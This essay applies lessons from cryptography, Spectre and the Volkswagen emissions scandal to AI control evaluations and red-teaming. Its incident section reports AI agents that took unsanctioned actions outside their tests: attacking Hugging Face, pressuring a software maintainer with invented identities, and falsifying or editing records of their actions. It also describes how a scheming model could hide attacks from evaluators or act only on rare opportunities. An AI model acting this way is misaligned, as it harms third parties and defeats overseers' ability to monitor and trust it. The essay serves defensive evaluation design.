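Coppersmith, who helped design DES, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that by 1974 the IBM team knew about an attack now called differential cryptanalysis, which studies how a difference between two messages affects their encrypted forms. The team built DES to resist it. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret because publishing them would have revealed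 an attack that worked on many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

Outside researchers worked out differential cryptanalysis much later. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher proposed by the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon published several papers on it. For about 16 years, anyone who judged a cipher only by the published attacks left out one of the most powerful.

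Coppersmith was defending his own work, and he admits he has strong opinions about it. But readers can check part of his account against the cipher. DES meets the design criteria he lists, and outsiders had already discovered several of them by studying the algorithm. They could see that somebody had chosen the details with care, but many guessed wrongly about the reason.

People who tested DES without knowing about differential cryptanalysis still reached roughly the right conclusion about its security, because the designers had allowed for that attack. Biham and Shamir's attack on the full cipher needs about 1.6 × 10^14 messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the secret key. A machine that encrypts a million bytes per second would take about 40 years to produce them. But the same testers, using the same list of attacks, would have overestimated the security of FEAL, and they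 had no way to tell which of the two conclusions was right.

In a control evaluation, a scheming model might know of an attack that the red team does not. IBM strengthened DES against the attack it kept secret, but a scheming model would have no reason to help strengthen the safeguards. Its position would be closer to that of a codebreaking agency that keeps quiet about an attack on other countries' ciphers. The history of DES shows that such a secret can last for many years, even while capable outsiders are looking for weaknesses.

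### What a proof leaves out

A mathematical proof of security can rule out attacks without anyone having to list them, but it covers only the kind of attacker it models. A typical proof shows that an attacker who can take only the actions in some set *A* cannot violate some property *P*. Even if the proof is correct, an attack can still succeed if the attacker does something outside *A* or causes harm without violating *P*.

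When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the router exchange a few messages, known as a handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved this handshake secure, and in 14 years of use nobody had found an attack on it other than password guessing. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens reported a new attack on it in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*.

Vanhoef (2017) explained in a talk of the same name what those proofs covered. One showed that the key stays secret, and another showed that the encryption method that uses the key is secure. The new attack contradicted neither proof. It made a device reinstall a key it was already using, which let the attacker decrypt or forge traffic without learning the key.

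The proofs were sound, but people had assumed that two secure parts would make a secure whole. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, from Galois, a company that specialises in this kind of proof, notes that researchers had verified only portions of the system. In Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green called the flaw "pretty straightforward" and was more interested in why it had lasted so long.

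A control evaluation can have the same gap if it defines success too narrowly. If the evaluators measure only whether a model can copy itself to an outside server, a perfect result is little evidence of whether the model could stay where it is and quietly damage the company's safety research.

Two flaws in computer processors, Spectre and Meltdown, allowed attacks outside *A*. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. When a guess is wrong, the processor throws the work away, but this left traces that an attacker could use to read private data. According to *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), people had assumed that wrong guesses did not matter for security because the processor undid them. Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and ARM in billions of devices.

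Many programming languages are supposed to stop one part of a program from reading another part's data, and researchers can prove that a language does this. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) explains that such proofs describe a simplified processor that carries out instructions correctly, without accounting for how long each instruction takes. Spectre relied on measuring those times. Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked at Google, wrote that "top minds" had overlooked the problem for decades.

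Researchers knew about timing attacks long before Spectre. Lampson listed timing among his covert channels in 1973, and researchers had demonstrated timing attacks on encryption by 1996. But these earlier attacks revealed only work that a program was supposed to do, so experts could look at what the program computed, decide which parts were sensitive and protect those. Spectre leaked information from work that should never have happened, which put all the data in a program's memory at risk, including data the program wasn't using.

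A threat map from 2017 could have listed timing leaks with reasonable safeguards and still have left out Spectre, because the people who drew it would have had too narrow an idea of what counted as a timing leak. This makes it harder to tell whether testers missed a whole kind of attack or only an instance of a kind they knew. A red team that checks only whether its list includes every kind of attack may not notice that it has defined one of them too narrowly.

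After reporting their results, Kocher and colleagues learned that Google's Project Zero had independently found some of the same things. Earlier research on processors had perhaps brought the idea within reach of several groups at once. If so, the decades before 2018 in which nobody reported the flaw were a poor guide to how soon somebody would find it.

Repairs were also difficult. A widely installed patch for Meltdown did not protect against Spectre. By 2019, Mcilroy and colleagues knew of no software fix that covered every form of the problem, so Google stopped relying on the programming language to keep websites' data apart in its Chrome browser and used separate processes instead.

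### Cars that detected the test

Regulators certify cars partly by running them through a fixed driving routine in a laboratory. This works if a car that is clean in the laboratory is about as clean on the road. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that were much dirtier on the road. The California Air Resources Board's press release *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes software that detected an official emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. The allegations covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. In normal driving, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that harm the lungs.

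The evidence that led to the discovery came from a small road study. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. They also put two of the cars through the standard laboratory test.

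| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads (about 10 times) | No result reported |

The researchers had ruled out several ordinary explanations. They had scanned the cars for fault codes and found none, and all three cars had fairly low mileage. They also started each drive with a warm engine, because high nitrogen oxide emissions usually come from cold starts. On a separate trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, Car B averaged six times the limit.

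More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software. The laboratory's measurements were accurate and repeatable, but they showed only how a car behaved during a test, so repeating them would have made regulators more confident in the wrong number. The road study succeeded because it measured emissions in the conditions regulators cared about, where the software did not detect a test and left the controls turned down.

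The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, commissioned the study to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions, not to catch a cheat, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. The researchers published their results in May 2014, and Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the cheating software almost 16 months later, in September 2015. High emissions on the road did not prove cheating, because cars and trucks can pollute more on the road for many reasons. The ICCT has since pointed to equipment failure, poor maintenance and badly designed tests, among others. Developers who notice that a model behaves differently in use than in testing will also have innocent explanations to work through.

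American law already banned "defeat devices", so regulators had thought of this kind of cheating, but their standard test could not reveal it. A red team can be in the same position if it lists evaluation awareness as a threat but runs all its experiments in an environment that the model can recognise as a test.

The remedy is less effective against a scheming model than it was against Volkswagen. The cars polluted in all normal driving, so almost any road test could have caught them. If a car had turned off its emissions controls on only one trip in 10,000, a study with 30 drives would have had about a 0.3% chance of catching it. A model that waits for one good opportunity is more like that car.

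### AI agents that went beyond their tests

In July 2026, AI agents attacked outside targets during tests at two organisations whose staff had not expected it. The larger incident happened at OpenAI during ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can break into software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the most its models could do, and relied on isolating the agents from each other and the internet.

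*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reports that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

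The set-up depended on several assumptions that turned out to be wrong:

- **The two barriers were independent.** The agents all used one internal service to install software. It became both the place where they exchanged messages and their way to the internet, so weaknesses in a single component undermined both barriers.
- **Agents would work alone.** Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached by itself, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. A test of one isolated agent could not have revealed this.
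- **The tasks were possible.** Some were impossible by accident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents made a mistaken assumption too. Many had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had done it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

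The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident later the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test on seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

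AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against real people. It did not tell them to leave people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It had also judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Security experts have long known that attackers deceive people, but AISI had not expected a model to try it unprompted in a test that was supposed to be about computers.

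Mythos 5 behaved this way in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, but that rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier one had left behind. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

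### The case against reading too much into the incidents

There is a good argument that these were failures of test design and supervision and reveal little about scheming. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a byproduct of trying to solve the test. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", which recalls the genies in stories who grant wishes in ways nobody wanted.

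The testers had also made misbehavior more likely. Some of the OpenAI agents' tasks had no solution. In several of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection its agents used, so they did not break out of their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and by the end of that month an internal team had seen both the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the messaging channel, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July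 the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not understand the significance of the messages.

However, some of the agents' behaviour resembled scheming more than an ordinary accident would. Agents at OpenAI went along with the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. They also looked for ways to tamper with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked contained some falsified material, though always on a small scale. When someone publicly challenged code that AISI's agent had submitted, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Faulty instructions do not fully explain AISI's results, because agents sometimes took unsanctioned actions even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

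This was concealment, but apparently to finish an assigned task, and nobody has shown that the agents had hidden aims of their own. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The evidence about OpenAI's agents is also limited, because Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at the company and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable. Cotra, one of the three investigators, still called the incident "a major warning shot" on her blog Planned Obsolescence.

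The incidents are weak evidence that models scheme, but much better evidence about how testers miss things. Differential cryptanalysis was missing from the public list because outsiders did not know about it. People at OpenAI had seen agents communicate and reach the internet weeks before the attack, but the company did not use this information to change how it ran the next test. This second problem is easier for a red team to fix because it doesn't require inventing new strategies. The team can go through the logs of earlier tests and add any unexpected behaviour to its list.

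Neither incident was a control evaluation, and the agents did not act as a careful schemer would. At OpenAI they sent tens of thousands of messages and overloaded a shared service until it failed. A model that wanted to stay hidden would probably draw less attention, so it might go unnoticed for longer than the few days or weeks it took to discover these agents.

### How often testers miss a kind of attack

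Like Stanford's historical examples, these cases are a biased sample, so they cannot show how often skilled testers overlook a whole kind of attack. They leave out evaluations whose testers foresaw everything, which makes oversights look more common than they are. They also leave out oversights that nobody has discovered yet, which has the opposite effect.

For example, suppose testers are known to have overlooked a whole kind of attack in ten of 1,000 evaluated systems. The true number could be 20, with half of the oversights discovered, or 200, with only 5% discovered. The ten known cases are therefore equally consistent with an oversight rate of 2% and one of 20%.

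The time each attack stayed hidden is misleading for a similar reason, because we can measure it only for attacks that were eventually found. Differential cryptanalysis was missing from the public literature for about 16 years and the Wi-Fi flaw went unnoticed for 14, but an attack that nobody has found yet may already have stayed hidden for longer than either.

To estimate a rate, researchers need to choose their cases before they know the results. Thompson and colleagues did this with three cars and found that two far exceeded the emissions limit on the road. Even if the cars had been drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of cars that far exceed the limit would run from about 9% to 99%. The researchers instead chose cars that differed in manufacturer or emissions technology, and they warned against generalising from them.

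AI developers could collect better evidence by having each red team list, before its evaluation begins, the kinds of attack it has considered. The developers would then report, for every evaluation, including the uneventful ones, whether anyone later found a kind that was not on the list. The number of oversights reported would still be a minimum, because some would not have been discovered yet.

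### Margins against unknown attacks

Cryptographers cannot list future attacks either, so they try to make a cipher stronger than the best known attack requires. Many ciphers scramble a message by repeating the same operation, and each repetition is called a round. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how many they can break. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and their attack on up to 15 rounds was faster than trying every key. The full cipher has 16 rounds, which left a margin of one round. Their later attack covered all 16 in theory, but it needed the impractical amount of data described earlier.

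The designers of DES's successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), left a larger safety margin. When they proposed AES, they knew of attacks faster than trying every key on versions with up to six rounds. They added four more, so the version with the shortest key has ten.

Extra rounds are valuable because designers can estimate how much harder they make an attack. Coppersmith's figures for DES allow a rough calculation:

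1. In each round, a differential attack has to get past at least 1.6 of the cipher's lookup tables on average.
2. It gets past each table with a probability of at most 1/4.
3. If the tables are independent, which Coppersmith treats as a simplification, each extra round multiplies the attack's chance of success by at most (1/4)^1.6, or about 1/9.
4. Four extra rounds multiply it by about 1/7,000, so the attacker needs roughly 7,000 times as many messages.

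This kind of margin protects against better versions of known attacks, and against new attacks that also become harder with every round. It gives much less protection against someone who learns the key by timing the computer that does the encryption, because that attacker does not have to undo the rounds.

AI safeguards have no obvious equivalent of a round. The closest substitute may be to weaken the safeguards on purpose, for example by removing half of the human reviewers, and see whether the red team then succeeds. If it still fails, the full safeguards have some margin against the attacks it tried. Clymer and colleagues similarly suggest testing whether a model fails even at much easier versions of a dangerous task.

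Developers do not know how much protection each additional safeguard provides. If four safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets through. If all four depend on the same component, a model that finds a flaw in that component may get past them all, and a fifth safeguard that also depends on it adds nothing. OpenAI's two barriers had this weakness, and OpenAI now says in its technical report that security controls must be independent of one another. A red team can find some of these shared dependencies by assuming that each component in turn has failed, as it might do to allow for undiscovered software flaws. But testing weakened safeguards does not reveal strategies that avoid the safeguards, just as breaking a cipher shortened to eight rounds does not reveal attacks that measure how long the cipher takes to run.
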